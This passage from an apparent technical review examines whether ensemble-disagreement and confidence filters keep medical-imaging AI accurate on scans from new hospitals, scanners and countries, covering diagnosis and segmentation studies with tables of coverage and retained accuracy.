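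In the 2023 study, the team removed patients whose records showed a brain tumour, a stroke or a head injury before training. "Alzheimer's" and "healthy" can both be wrong for these patients' scans. The team did not run the scans through the ensemble, which would have shown how many it excluded. A similar exclusion in the 2025 study covered 3,857 of 14,872 Mass General patients, about a quarter. A hospital that installed the filter would have to remove such patients by other means or hope that the networks disagreed about them.

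### Diagnoses taken from prescriptions

Leming and colleagues assumed that a patient had Alzheimer's disease if the records showed a prescription for galantamine, rivastigmine, donepezil or memantine, or a particular diagnosis code. No doctor reviewed the scans or the patients to establish who had the disease. The researchers chose this approach because hospitals record prescriptions more consistently than diagnoses, and they acknowledge that it is imperfect.

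The 2023 paper gives the diagnosis code for Alzheimer's disease as G35 in ICD-10, the international list of disease codes, but G35 means multiple sclerosis. The code for Alzheimer's is G30, as the table of patients in Leming and Im shows. G35 is probably a misprint, since the 2023 paper elsewhere describes the codes as indicating Alzheimer's. If the team's software did search for G35, some patients with multiple sclerosis went into the Alzheimer's group. They would tend to be much younger than Alzheimer's patients and to have a different kind of brain damage.

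The prescriptions are a bigger worry because they affect far more patients. Doctors also prescribe these drugs for other kinds of dementia. In the 2025 study, a broad dementia label based on the same four drugs and a wider range of codes covered 2,734 training patients, while only 265 had the code for Alzheimer's disease itself. Leming and Im describe the broad label as weaker than the others they used. The "Alzheimer's" group in the 2023 study may therefore include many people with other dementias. Conversely, the control group could include people with undiagnosed, untreated Alzheimer's disease, because *Multi-confound regression adversarial network for deep learning-based diagnosis*, an early version of the paper, describes it as a "non-medicated control group".

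Wrong labels can make an ensemble look worse than it is. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect reader would score only 90%. Wrong labels can also make an ensemble look better, because networks trained on prescriptions may learn which patients tend to get the drugs, and this raises their test scores. Without a sample of carefully reviewed diagnoses, we can't tell which effect was larger.

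Leming and colleagues compare their networks' accuracy on the retained scans with the 85% to 90% that networks usually reach on research scans. In their review, Leming, Bron and colleagues report an average of 83.4% among studies with no sign of data leakage. But the comparison favors the filter, because a typical research study scores its network on every test scan, including the hard ones.

The authors think that accurate readings of 29.4% of routine scans would be useful to radiologists, but concede that this "still omits over two-thirds of all data". They defend the system by arguing that it gives fewer unreliable answers than one that reads every scan. For every 1,000 scans in the whole set, it would give an answer for 294, get about 29 of those wrong and leave 706 for a doctor. For every 1,000 in the age-matched sample, it would give an answer for 179, get about 37 wrong and leave 821.

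## Diagnostic filters on new scanners, hospitals and countries

A hospital that installs a filter usually gets a threshold that someone else chose using other scans. A realistic test therefore fixes the threshold using data from the original source, then measures coverage and retained accuracy on scans from a new source. If the filter works, the networks disagree more often on the new scans, so coverage falls while retained accuracy stays about the same.

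Few published tests do all of this. Some researchers choose a new threshold for each hospital, and others exclude a fixed share of scans, so coverage cannot fall. The Mass General Brigham team kept its threshold fixed, but coverage was not consistently lower for scans from outside hospitals.

### A frozen policy for thyroid ultrasound

Sadib and colleagues ran the full test on ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. They trained their five networks on TN5000, a public collection of 5,000 images, and tested the system on 614 images from another collection, TN3K. Under this test, a radiologist reads an image if the networks' mutual information is high or if the averaged probability of cancer is neither low nor high. They set the mutual information threshold so that a chosen share of development images would pass. They set the two probability cut-offs so that, on those images, at least 98% of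 the "no biopsy" suggestions and 95% of the biopsy recommendations would be right. They then kept all three settings fixed.

On TN3K, the AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.787. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability of cancer and the actual share of cancerous nodules, rose from 1.4 to 19.0 percentage points.

The share of images sent to a radiologist also rose, from 31.1% on TN5000 to 63.0% on TN3K, under a policy designed to pass 80% of images through the disagreement check. The study's headline figures are 31.1% for TN5000 and 83.7% for TN3K, but the second comes from a policy designed to pass 50% of images. Under that policy, only 20.5% of the TN3K images passed the check.

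Part of this increase came from the mix of patients. Cancers made up 71.5% of the TN5000 images but only 38.4% of the TN3K images. In TN5000, the 80% policy sent 60% of benign nodules to review, compared with 20% of cancers. At the same rates, about 44% of the TN3K images would have gone to review. The actual share was 19 points higher, which suggests that the new images were also harder for the networks, as they must be for the filter to detect unfamiliar scans.

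However, the system was less accurate on the TN3K images it answered than on the TN5000 images it answered. Under the 80% policy, it answered 3,443 of the TN5000 images and was wrong on 162 of them, or 4.7%. It answered 227 of the TN3K images and was wrong on 83, or 36.6%. The table gives the TN3K results for all five policies the team tried. The last column is calculated from the ensemble's accuracy on all 614 images, which was 66.8% when a probability above 50% counted as cancer.

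| Share meant to pass the disagreement check | Images answered | Wrong | Accuracy on answered images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 (16%) | 22 | 78.0% | 64.6% |
| 70% | 184 (30%) | 62 | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| 80% | 227 (37%) | 83 | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| 90% | 158 (26%) | 35 | 77.8% | 62.9% |
| 95% | 160 (26%) | 35 | 78.1% | 62.8% |

Under the 80% policy, the ensemble would have been more accurate on the images it sent to the radiologist than on those it answered. Excluding the same number of images at random would have made it slightly more accurate on the images it answered.

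The 90% and 95% policies answered fewer images than the 80% policy, even though their disagreement checks were looser. The team chose a new probability cut-off for each policy, and a looser check lets through harder images, so a stricter cut-off was needed to keep 95% of the biopsy recommendations right. The 95% policy therefore relied mostly on confidence, while the 50% policy relied much more on disagreement. Both were about 78% accurate on the TN3K images they answered, but the 95% policy answered 160 images and the 50% policy only 100. With so few images, this is only weak evidence that confidence is the better filter, but it is consistent with the earlier comparison on TN5000, where mutual information ranked errors worse than the averaged probability did. When the team also used the averaged probability for the first check on TN5000, the review rate hardly changed, but the number of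 cancers with a "no biopsy" suggestion fell from 14 to about five.

The different mix of patients does not explain most of the loss in accuracy. If the 80% policy had treated benign and cancerous nodules as it did in TN5000, it would have been right on about 88% of the TN3K images it answered, not 63%. All of its errors on TN3K were biopsy recommendations for benign nodules, and the share of benign nodules that got one rose from 10% to 22%. The system suggested "no biopsy" for none of the 236 cancers, but it made only six such suggestions, so this is weak evidence of their safety.

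Image cropping may explain some of the rest. The networks received only the area around each nodule. The team cropped the TN5000 images using rectangles that came with them, and the TN3K images using detailed outlines of the nodules. The crops could differ in how much surrounding tissue they showed, even if the ultrasound machines were identical. Sadib and colleagues could not separate this effect from the others. A hospital would also have to find and mark the nodules before using the system, which could add errors.

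The frozen settings were not very stable even on familiar images. When the team repeated the whole procedure on five divisions of TN5000, setting the thresholds on 400 images each time, the review rate ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%. TN5000 also has no patient identifiers, so images of one patient may have appeared in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the results on familiar images.

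### Confident errors on retinal photographs from India

A filter can also fail on the images it ranks as most confident, which are supposed to be the safest. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes, once it was serious enough for referral to an eye specialist. They trained the networks on 35,126 photographs of the retina from EyePACS, an American collection. They then tested them on more EyePACS photographs and on 2,929 from APTOS, a collection from India with different patients and cameras.

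Each ensemble had three members. Band and colleagues ranked the photographs by how close the averaged probability was to 0 or 1, and kept the most confident 50% or 30% of each test set. This shows how well the score ranks errors, but not how many Indian photographs a threshold chosen on American ones would exclude.

The table compares the accuracy of a single network with that of three kinds of ensemble. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network each time it runs, so the same network gives different outputs. Variational networks learn a range of values for each weight instead of one.

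| System | US: all | US: top 30% | India: all | India: top 50% | India: top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Standard ensemble | 90.3% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Ensemble with dropout | 91.6% | 98.4% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Variational ensemble | 87.8% | 96.7% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

On the Indian photographs, the standard ensemble's accuracy rose to 92.4% when it kept only the more confident half, then fell to 90.1% when it kept only the most confident 30%. By the accuracy identity, it was right on about 96% of the photographs that it kept at 50% coverage but excluded at 30%, so its most confident answers were less accurate than its moderately confident ones. The drop is not large compared with the variation between training runs, which gave standard errors of about one point.

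The AUROC on the kept photographs fell much further, from 0.942 with no exclusions to 0.912 at 50% coverage and 0.674 at 30%. Accuracy can be 90% despite a low AUROC if most of the kept photographs show healthy eyes and the ensemble confidently misreads some of the few diseased ones. A screening programme would want a filter to exclude those misread photographs.

Testing the ensemble without exclusions would not have revealed the problem. Its AUROC was higher on the Indian photographs (0.942) than on the American ones (0.903). On the Indian photographs, nearly all the systems also exceeded the British National Health Service's minimum for automated screening (85% sensitivity and 80% specificity), while only those with dropout did so on the American photographs.

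With half the photographs kept, the standard ensemble was more accurate than the single network by 1.3 points in the American set and 4.8 points in the Indian set. Averaging several networks may therefore improve the ranking of errors more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. This is somewhat more encouraging for ensembles than Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement adds little information beyond one network's confidence, though it concerns the averaged probability and not disagreement itself.

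A developer could not have chosen the best system for India from the American results. The ensemble with dropout was the most accurate on American photographs, but excluding its less confident answers barely helped in India. The variational ensemble was the best in India with exclusions, although it was the least accurate of the four on American photographs without exclusions.

Band and colleagues also tested a change in the severity of disease. They trained networks on eyes with at most moderate retinopathy and tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe cases from the same American collection. This time, excluding the less confident answers steadily improved accuracy. One network with dropout made no errors once it had excluded about half the severe cases, while an ordinary network had to exclude nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same. Severe retinopathy mostly looks like a stronger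 form of the moderate disease, which probably made this change easier to handle than a new country. Even so, variational networks missed many severe cases with high confidence, although an ensemble of them had done best in India.

### Pathology slides from other laboratories

In pathology, slide images differ between laboratories because of how each one cuts, stains and digitises tissue. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals. They trained networks to classify small tiles of these slides as tumour or not, using 383,406 tiles from three hospitals that used one make of scanner. They then tested the networks on 255,968 tiles from two hospitals that each used another make. They took this design from a 2023 benchmark by Mehrtens and colleagues, which compared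 common uncertainty estimates on pathology images.

A credal ensemble treats its members' outputs as a range of plausible probabilities. With two classes, the disagreement score is the width of that range, which is the highest probability minus the lowest. In the earlier example of nine networks at 0.97 and one at 0.30, the score is 0.67, so a single network with a different output can make the score high.

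Wang and colleagues proposed CreDRO, a version that trains each member with a different emphasis on difficult tiles. In every batch of training tiles, the first of five networks learns only from the half with the largest errors. The share rises in equal steps until the fifth network learns from the whole batch. The researchers reasoned that difficult tiles might resemble tiles from another hospital, so disagreement between these members should reflect more than differences in their random starting weights.

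Researchers compared CreDRO with a standard ensemble and with CreDE, an older credal method in which each network outputs its own lower and upper probability. They excluded the most uncertain tiles first, according to each method's score, and measured accuracy on the rest. CreDRO performed best overall. With CreDE, accuracy fell as the system excluded more tiles, because it read the excluded tiles more accurately than the ones it kept. CreDE's uncertainty scores were low on most tiles and barely differed between right and wrong readings.

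This problem did not appear in tests on everyday photographs. With five members, CreDE separated familiar photographs from all five unfamiliar collections better than the standard ensemble did, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.94. The comparison is not exact, because the networks in the two experiments had different designs. Still, a method that detects unfamiliar images well may not rank errors properly at a new hospital.

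The test is also smaller than it looks from the number of tiles, since Camelyon17 has only 50 annotated slides across all five hospitals. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at every exclusion rate but did not fix a threshold in advance.

A simple vote did better in a study of ovarian cancer. In *How to learn with intentional mistakes*, Mayer, Gretser and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish cancerous from healthy tissue in tiles from one of two hospitals, site A or site B. Slides from site A were mostly of good quality, and those from site B were often worse. The team also tested the networks on 41 slides from University Hospital Frankfurt, which supplied no training data. Single networks trained at site A had a median accuracy of 96.2% on new slides from that site, 82.2% on slides from site B and 89.4% on slides from Frankfurt.

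The team then combined 15 networks, each trained on a different selection of patients, and kept a tile only if all 15 agreed. To keep the networks from agreeing too readily, it gave 15% of the training tiles the wrong label. This made individual networks less accurate, but their majority vote lost less than two points on slides from site A and Frankfurt and gained about seven on the lower-quality slides from site B. The wrong labels improved accuracy on unfamiliar, low-quality slides only when the training tiles from each patient were all cancerous or all healthy.

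Requiring all the networks to agree removed more than half of the tiles. Whichever hospital supplied the training data, the rule removed the fewest tiles from that hospital and the most from Frankfurt. Accuracy on the remaining Frankfurt tiles rose to the level of the training hospital, and accuracy was close to 100% in most test sets. A filter for unfamiliar scans should produce this pattern, and the rule did not need a new threshold at each hospital.

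The filter did more than remove poor images. The team also tried two programs that check the quality of pathology slides, HistoQC and PathProfiler. Removing the tiles that these programs rejected left accuracy unchanged at sites A and B and raised it only slightly in some runs at Frankfurt. Many of the tiles on which the networks disagreed had low contrast, but HistoQC kept some tiles that the networks misread and removed others on which they agreed.

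However, some choices behind this result may have made it look better. Mayer and colleagues compared seven levels of wrong labels on the test sets before using 15% for the agreement results, so those sets may have influenced the choice. Before the experiments, they also trained networks to find tiles that might be mislabeled. A pathologist rechecked the tiles these networks misclassified, corrected some labels, and removed 29 Frankfurt tiles and 98 from the other hospitals that could not be labeled. Checking only misclassified tiles tends to raise measured accuracy, although correcting mistakes is reasonable. Each test set from sites A and B contained only seven patients.

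The deliberate errors may also partly explain the low coverage, because they make networks disagree on familiar tiles too. Low coverage may be acceptable in pathology, where a slide contains many tiles and a system might still reach a diagnosis after discarding half of them. But a filter that discards the scans of half of all patients leaves those patients without an automatic answer.

### Prostate MRI with a new threshold at each hospital

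In a 2023 study of cancer on MRI and CT, Alves and colleagues proposed using the spread of an ensemble's outputs to find scans the system was likely to misread. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to prostate MRI at three hospitals that had supplied no training data. It used the same detection program as Alves and colleagues, an ensemble of 15 networks trained on 7,756 Siemens-scanner examinations from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands.

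The team compared two scores: the distance of the average probability from 0.5 and the standard deviation of the 15 probabilities. It chose each score's threshold separately at each hospital, using Youden's J and the known diagnoses.

| Hospital | Examinations | Kept by average | AUROC | Kept by standard deviation | AUROC | Standard deviation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University Medical Center Groningen | 689 | 67% | 0.72 | 33% | 0.72 | 0.094 |
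| Martini Ziekenhuis | 723 | 66% | 0.68 | 34% | 0.78 | 0.087 |
| Trondheim University Hospital | 200 | 63% | 0.91 | 31% | 0.95 | 0.037 |

Filtering by the standard deviation seems to have done better at two of the three hospitals, but it kept only about half as many examinations as filtering by the average. At University Medical Center Groningen, filtering by the average achieved the same AUROC on twice as many examinations. None of the differences in AUROC was statistically significant, so the study gives little reason to prefer disagreement to confidence.

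The team fitted each hospital's threshold to local results, so the similar coverage at the three hospitals does not show that the filter transferred well. The thresholds differed a lot. Using 0.094 at Trondheim instead of the chosen 0.037 would have kept more examinations, possibly with a lower AUROC. Testing a threshold on the same examinations used to fit it also tends to overstate how well it would work on new patients. Fransen and colleagues conclude that each hospital needs its own threshold.

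They also estimated how many examinations the ensemble could read without a radiologist. The combined system had to find at least as many cancers as the radiologists alone, but its specificity could be up to ten points lower, which would mean more unnecessary biopsies. The ensemble could have read 20% of the examinations at University Medical Center Groningen and 10% at Martini Ziekenhuis, but it would not have significantly reduced the radiologists' workload at Trondheim. If specificity could fall by only five points, the reduction was not significant at any of the hospitals.

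The Trondheim results show why a high AUROC on the kept examinations is not enough. Both the ensemble and the radiologists did best there, with the radiologists finding 95% of the cancers at a specificity of 78%. At the other two hospitals, the radiologists found 83% and 86% of the cancers, with specificities of 58% and 54%. Trondheim also had the fewest examinations, which made a small benefit harder to detect.

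The comparison may favour the radiologists, because patients whose scans they judged unsuspicious had no biopsy and counted as free of cancer. If the ensemble detected a cancer that the radiologist had missed, it would usually have counted as a false alarm.

### Excluding slices instead of whole scans

If only part of a scan is unfamiliar, a system can ignore that part and still give an answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Reliable Classification* (de Vente, van Ginneken and colleagues, 2023) tried this on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which builds a three-dimensional picture of the retina from many slices. Five networks graded age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. They learned from 1,937 scans made on Heidelberg machines and were tested on scans from two other manufacturers, Topcon and Bioptigen.

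Each network read every slice separately. The system then scored each stage of disease by the slice that gave it the highest score, so a single damaged slice, such as one that came out black because the patient blinked, could determine the grade of the whole scan. To prevent this, the team calculated an uncertainty score for each slice from the ensemble's averaged probabilities. One version of the method removed slices above a threshold, and the other reduced their influence. The team chose the settings for both versions using Heidelberg scans and kept them for the other machines.

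The next table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human graders. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. For the Heidelberg and Topcon scans, the team used a form of kappa that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones.

| Test scans | All slices used equally | Uncertain slices removed | Uncertain slices given less weight |
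|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg (680) | 0.873 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| Topcon (1,184) | 0.624 | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| Bioptigen (384) | 0.757 | 0.806 | 0.783 |
| Topcon scans with blinks (33) | 0.479 | 0.514 | 0.708 |

The abstract describes a slight decrease from 0.861 on Heidelberg scans to 0.708 on scans from other manufacturers that contained artefacts. The second figure comes from only 33 scans, with a margin of error of 0.184. On the full set of Topcon scans, agreement was 0.643, hardly better than the 0.624 the same ensemble achieved without excluding anything. Removing slices helped more on the Bioptigen scans, where it raised agreement from 0.757 to 0.806, a statistically significant improvement.

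The result also depended on the choice of score. Four of the five scores the team tried gave lower agreement on the full Topcon set than using all slices equally. The variance between the members' probabilities did worst, with an agreement of 0.583. The only score that helped was a form of entropy that gives more weight to uncertainty between distant stages of disease than between neighbouring ones. The rationale is that a damaged slice may produce uncertainty about whether the disease is absent or advanced, while a borderline case produces uncertainty between two adjacent stages. But the team compared the five scores on the Topcon test scans themselves, so this score's advantage may be partly luck.

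There is some evidence that the score found unfamiliar material. When de Vente and colleagues inspected the 1% of Topcon slices with the highest uncertainty, more than half had visible faults from scanning. The method is less useful when the whole scan looks different, since there may be no familiar slices left to use. It can also discard the only slices that show a disease, if that disease is difficult for the networks. De Vente and colleagues suggest warning the user in such cases.

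### Coverage and retained accuracy compared

The table summarises the results on unfamiliar data. "Frozen" means that the developers fixed the exclusion settings before testing on the new source.

| Study and shift | Rule | Threshold | Coverage on new data | Retained accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadib and colleagues: thyroid ultrasound, new collection | Mutual information, then averaged probability; five networks | Frozen, 80% policy | 37%, down from 69% | 63.4%, down from 95.3% |
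| Band and colleagues: retinal photographs, US to India | Averaged probability; three networks | Fixed share of test set | 50% or 30% by design | 92.4% or 90.1%, compared with 87.5% for all images |
| Wang and colleagues: lymph-node slides, new hospitals and scanners | Range of members' probabilities (CreDRO) or of predicted bounds (CreDE); five networks | None; all exclusion rates tested | Varied by design | Best with CreDRO; fell with more exclusions for CreDE |
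| Mayer and colleagues: ovarian slides, new hospital | Unanimous vote; 15 networks | Unanimity everywhere | Less than half of tiles overall; lowest at the external hospital | Rose to the level of the training hospital |
| Fransen and colleagues: prostate MRI, three new hospitals | Standard deviation; 15 networks | Chosen at each hospital | 31% to 34% | AUROC of 0.72 to 0.95 |
| de Vente and colleagues: retinal OCT, Topcon scanner | Entropy of each slice; five networks | Frozen | Every scan answered; uncertain slices given less weight | Kappa of 0.643, compared with 0.624 without exclusions |

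## Filters for organ and tumour outlines

Most of the networks described so far give a diagnosis. Many others outline an organ or a tumour, a task called segmentation, so that doctors can measure it or aim radiotherapy at it. A segmentation network labels every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, as inside or outside the structure. Five networks can therefore agree or disagree at millions of points in one CT scan, and a filter has to combine these comparisons into a single number to decide whether to keep the scan.

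### From millions of voxels to one score

Averaging the disagreement over all the voxels, the obvious method, can hide a serious local failure. Suppose three networks outline the liver in a scan that covers 40 litres of the body. Networks A and B each outline 1,500 mL, and their outlines overlap by 1,470 mL. Network C misses the left lobe and outlines only 1,200 mL, all within that overlap. The networks disagree about 330 mL, which is a large part of a liver but only 0.8% of the scan. The average also depends on the size of the organ. Networks routinely differ slightly along a boundary, and a large organ has more boundary, so a well-outlined large organ can score worse than a badly outlined small one.

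A better method is to compare the outlines with each other. The Dice score of two outlines $A$ and $B$ is twice the volume they share divided by the sum of their volumes, and the mean pairwise Dice score averages this over every pair of the $n$ members:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A|+|B|}, \qquad \bar D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} D(A_i,A_j)$$

The disagreement score is $1-\bar D$. Voxels that every network leaves outside the organ do not affect it, so the score no longer depends on the size of the scan.

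Dice still takes no account of where the outlines differ. Suppose network C had found the whole liver but drawn its boundary 2 mm inside A's. If the liver has a surface of 1,500 square centimetres, C's outline would again be about 300 mL too small, and its Dice score with A would be 0.89, the same as when it missed a lobe. Surface Dice separates the two cases. It is the share of points on the two surfaces that lie within a tolerance $\tau$ of the other surface. If $S_A$ is the set of points on A's surface and $S_{A\to B}$ the subset within $\tau$ of B's surface, then

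$$D_\tau(A,B) = \frac{|S_{A\to B}|+|S_{B\to A}|}{|S_A|+|S_B|}$$

With a tolerance of 2 mm, the slightly shrunken outline scores 1. For the missing lobe, suppose A and B each have 1,000 surface points, 300 of them on the left lobe. C has 800, of which 100 lie on the false edge where it cuts the lobe off. When C is compared with A or B, 700 points on each surface match, so the score is 1,400 / 1,800, or 0.78.

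| Pair | Dice | Surface Dice, 2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| A and C (lobe missing) | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| B and C (lobe missing) | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Mean of the three pairs | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Both scores need a convention for empty outlines. If every network misses a tumour, all the outlines are empty. Software often sets the Dice score of two empty outlines to 1, so the filter keeps the scan. Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *IMPACT-Seg* with a system that outlines 126 structures. They scored each structure separately, for instance by averaging, across its outline, the share of five networks that voted against the majority. This lets a hospital reject one bad outline and keep the other 125. But a structure that the system missed entirely has no outline to average over, and they counted such cases separately as undetectable failures.

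### The benchmark of failure-detection methods

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared pairwise Dice with its main alternatives on six datasets.

| Task | Training cases | Test cases | What changed in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, single MRI slices | 939 | 313, each with four corrupted copies | Artificial image faults |
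| Brain tumour, MRI | 235 | 100 | More low-grade tumours |
| Heart, MRI | 190 | 450 | Three makes of scanner absent from training |
| Prostate, MRI | 26 | 92 | Five new institutions |
| COVID-19 lung damage, CT | 160 | 109 | New institutions |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 367 | 122 | Nothing |

They defined the error of each outline as 1 minus its Dice score against an expert's outline, rather than counting outlines as right or wrong. They then computed the area under the risk-coverage curve as for a classifier.

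Pairwise Dice among five separately trained networks was the best method overall and came close to a perfect ranking on most datasets. Pairwise Dice among repeated runs of one network with dropout was a close second. A separate network trained to predict the quality of an outline often ranked third, but it performed badly on the prostate and COVID-19 data. The usual baseline, one network's entropy averaged over all voxels, was clearly better than random exclusion on only two datasets. The order hardly changed when the team measured error by the distance between boundaries instead of by Dice, so pairwise Dice did not rank first merely because Dice also defined the error.

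Excluding scans improved the average quality of the remaining outlines. On the kidney and COVID-19 data, the area for pairwise Dice was more than 0.1 below that of the baseline, so the mean Dice score on kept scans was more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all levels of coverage. Some of that gain came from the ensemble drawing better outlines before any scans were excluded, since the baseline used only one network. The filter missed some failures, including a kidney scan on which all five networks outlined the same tissue outside the kidneys.

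Zenk and colleagues also tested a detector based on the distance between a scan's internal features and those of the training scans. It was the best at finding unfamiliar scans on most datasets, but it was not among the best at finding bad outlines.

One weakness of such benchmarks is that they usually mix scans from several hospitals. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, trained five networks on prostate scans from one hospital and tested them on 86 scans from the same five outside sources that Zenk and colleagues used. The mean Dice score ranged from 0.18 at one source to 0.89 at another, so a filter could look good just by ranking the sources by difficulty. One filter that examined only the images, not the outlines, benefited in this way. Its area was 0.055 above that of a perfect ranking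 when all the scans were in one list, but the gap averaged 0.075 when each source's scans were ranked separately. For pairwise Dice, the average gap within sources was 0.037, though this figure is imprecise (95% interval 0.014 to 0.057). Results within each source are the better guide for a hospital that receives scans from one unfamiliar scanner.

### Does it take several networks?

For classifiers, disagreement among networks added little to one network's confidence. The evidence is more favourable for outlines, but part of the advantage seems to come from comparing whole outlines, whether or not they come from separately trained networks. The benchmark supports this, because dropout performed strongly there and needs only one trained network.

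Le, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, provide a closer comparison. They trained networks to outline gliomas, a kind of brain tumour, on either the public BraTS collection or UTSW, a collection from the University of Texas Southwestern. They counted the worst fifth of outlines in each test as failures. Their own method uses one network. It replaces certain statistics of the scan's internal features with those of training scans, roughly imitating a change of scanner, and measures how much the outline moves. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failures.

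| Trained on, tested on | One network: entropy | Three networks: pairwise comparison of outlines | One network: altered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS, BraTS | 0.871 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| BraTS, UTSW | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.893 |
| UTSW, BraTS | 0.760 | 0.808 | 0.842 |
| UTSW, UTSW | 0.905 | 0.852 | 0.826 |

Disagreement among three networks beat one network's entropy in both tests on a new collection. But the single-network method did about as well as the three networks, and so did a simpler method that compared one network's outlines of several altered copies of the scan (0.893 and 0.790 on the new collections). For outlines, having several to compare may therefore matter more than training networks separately.

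In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a test on 271 brain tumour scans, severe blurring raised the disagreement among three separately trained networks by about 31%, and severe uneven brightness raised it by about 23%. A single network's confidence barely changed, even though its outlines got worse. These faults were artificial, so they are easier to grade than the differences between real scanners but may not resemble them.

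### A liver model in clinical use

The most realistic test comes from the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, where Bennett, Woodland and colleagues studied a liver-outlining model that the hospital had already deployed (*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, 2026). The model consists of five networks from cross-validation on 2,840 scans, so any two share most of their training data. Because all five already run on every scan, comparing their outlines takes almost no extra computation.

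The team took one scan from each of 400 patients to set the thresholds, and one from each of another 400 for the internal test. The external test used scans of 100 patients from 69 sites in seven countries, taken on 31 scanner models. These were routine scans with no expert outline to compare against, so readers judged whether the model's outline was usable. For the first 400 patients, one radiologist counted an outline as a failure if it needed edits on at least 10% of the slices showing the liver. For the test patients, the same radiologist and two other readers each scored the outline from 1 to 5, and it failed if a majority gave it 3 or below, meaning it needed major editing.

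The readers found 13 failures in the internal test and five in the external one. In the most common failure, the outline missed part of an enlarged left lobe. Others involved large cysts, widespread tumours or a swollen stomach. Unusual anatomy was therefore a more visible cause of failure than unusual scanners.

Bennett and colleagues used Youden's J to set a threshold for each score, then kept the thresholds fixed. The next table compares four of their six scores. The last column is calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

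| Score | Failures caught: internal, external | Good outlines flagged: internal, external | Flagged outlines that had failed: internal, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise surface Dice (2 mm) | 13 of 13, 5 of 5 | 12%, 23% | 22%, 19% |
| Pairwise Dice | 11 of 13, 5 of 5 | 23%, 24% | 11%, 18% |
| Voxel-by-voxel ensemble uncertainty | 10 of 13, 5 of 5 | 37%, 46% | 7%, 10% |
| Highest class probability | 7 of 13, 2 of 5 | 20%, 48% | 8%, 4% |

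Pairwise surface Dice, which the team introduced in this study, caught every failure. The highest class probability was nearly useless on external scans, where 4% of the outlines it flagged had failed, compared with 5% of all outlines. Two adjusted versions of that score did no better. The ensemble's voxel-by-voxel uncertainty caught most failures but flagged many more good outlines than either pairwise score.

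At both sites, only about one in five of the outlines flagged by pairwise surface Dice had failed (13 of about 59 in the internal test and five of about 27 in the external test). Specificity fell from 0.88 in the internal test to 0.77 in the external test, but failures were slightly more common in the external scans, so this proportion hardly changed. It depends heavily on the failure rate. If an improved model failed on only 1% of scans and the specificity stayed at 0.88, about one in 13 flagged outlines would have failed.

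Coverage fell from about 85% on internal scans to 73% on external ones, with no failures among the kept scans at either site. A filter with a fixed threshold should behave this way on new scanners, and the result is much better than the thyroid ultrasound system's. But there were few failures to catch. The published 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from 100% to 100%, because the team computed it by resampling the test scans, and resampling a set with no missed failures can never produce one. An exact binomial interval runs from 75% to 100% for the internal scans and from 48% to 100% for the external ones. With no failures among the 73 external scans that the filter kept, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 4% of kept outlines fail, compared with the 5% that failed without any filter.

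The result also depends on how failure is defined. The radiologist whose judgements set the thresholds rejected 10% of the internal outlines and 12% of the external ones, while 3% and 5% were rejected by at least two of the three readers. On the first 400 patients, judged by that radiologist alone, pairwise surface Dice reached a J of 0.64, compared with 0.88 in the internal test. If its specificity on those patients was also 0.88, it caught only 76% of the failures that radiologist identified. The perfect sensitivity therefore applies to failures that at least two readers recognised.

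A hospital would have to reset the threshold whenever it updated the model. The filter flagged any scan with a mean pairwise surface Dice below about 0.997, so if retraining changed the networks' usual agreement by a few thousandths, the set of flagged scans could change considerably. Resetting the threshold requires known failures, and Bennett and colleagues point out that these are slow to find when the model seldom fails. At the internal test's 3% failure rate, someone would have to review about 400 outlines to find 13 failures.

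### Tumours at other hospitals

Tumours are harder to outline than livers, and excluding patients with the smallest tumours can greatly raise the average score. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained networks on 103 patients with treated liver cancer and tested them on 118 patients from a collection with mostly untreated tumours. They filtered scans by confidence, not disagreement. Their best design, an ensemble of five networks, had a mean Dice score of 0.366 on all the scans and 0.516 on the most confident 70%. The share of scans on which the ensemble missed the tumour completely fell from 28.8% to 7.2%.

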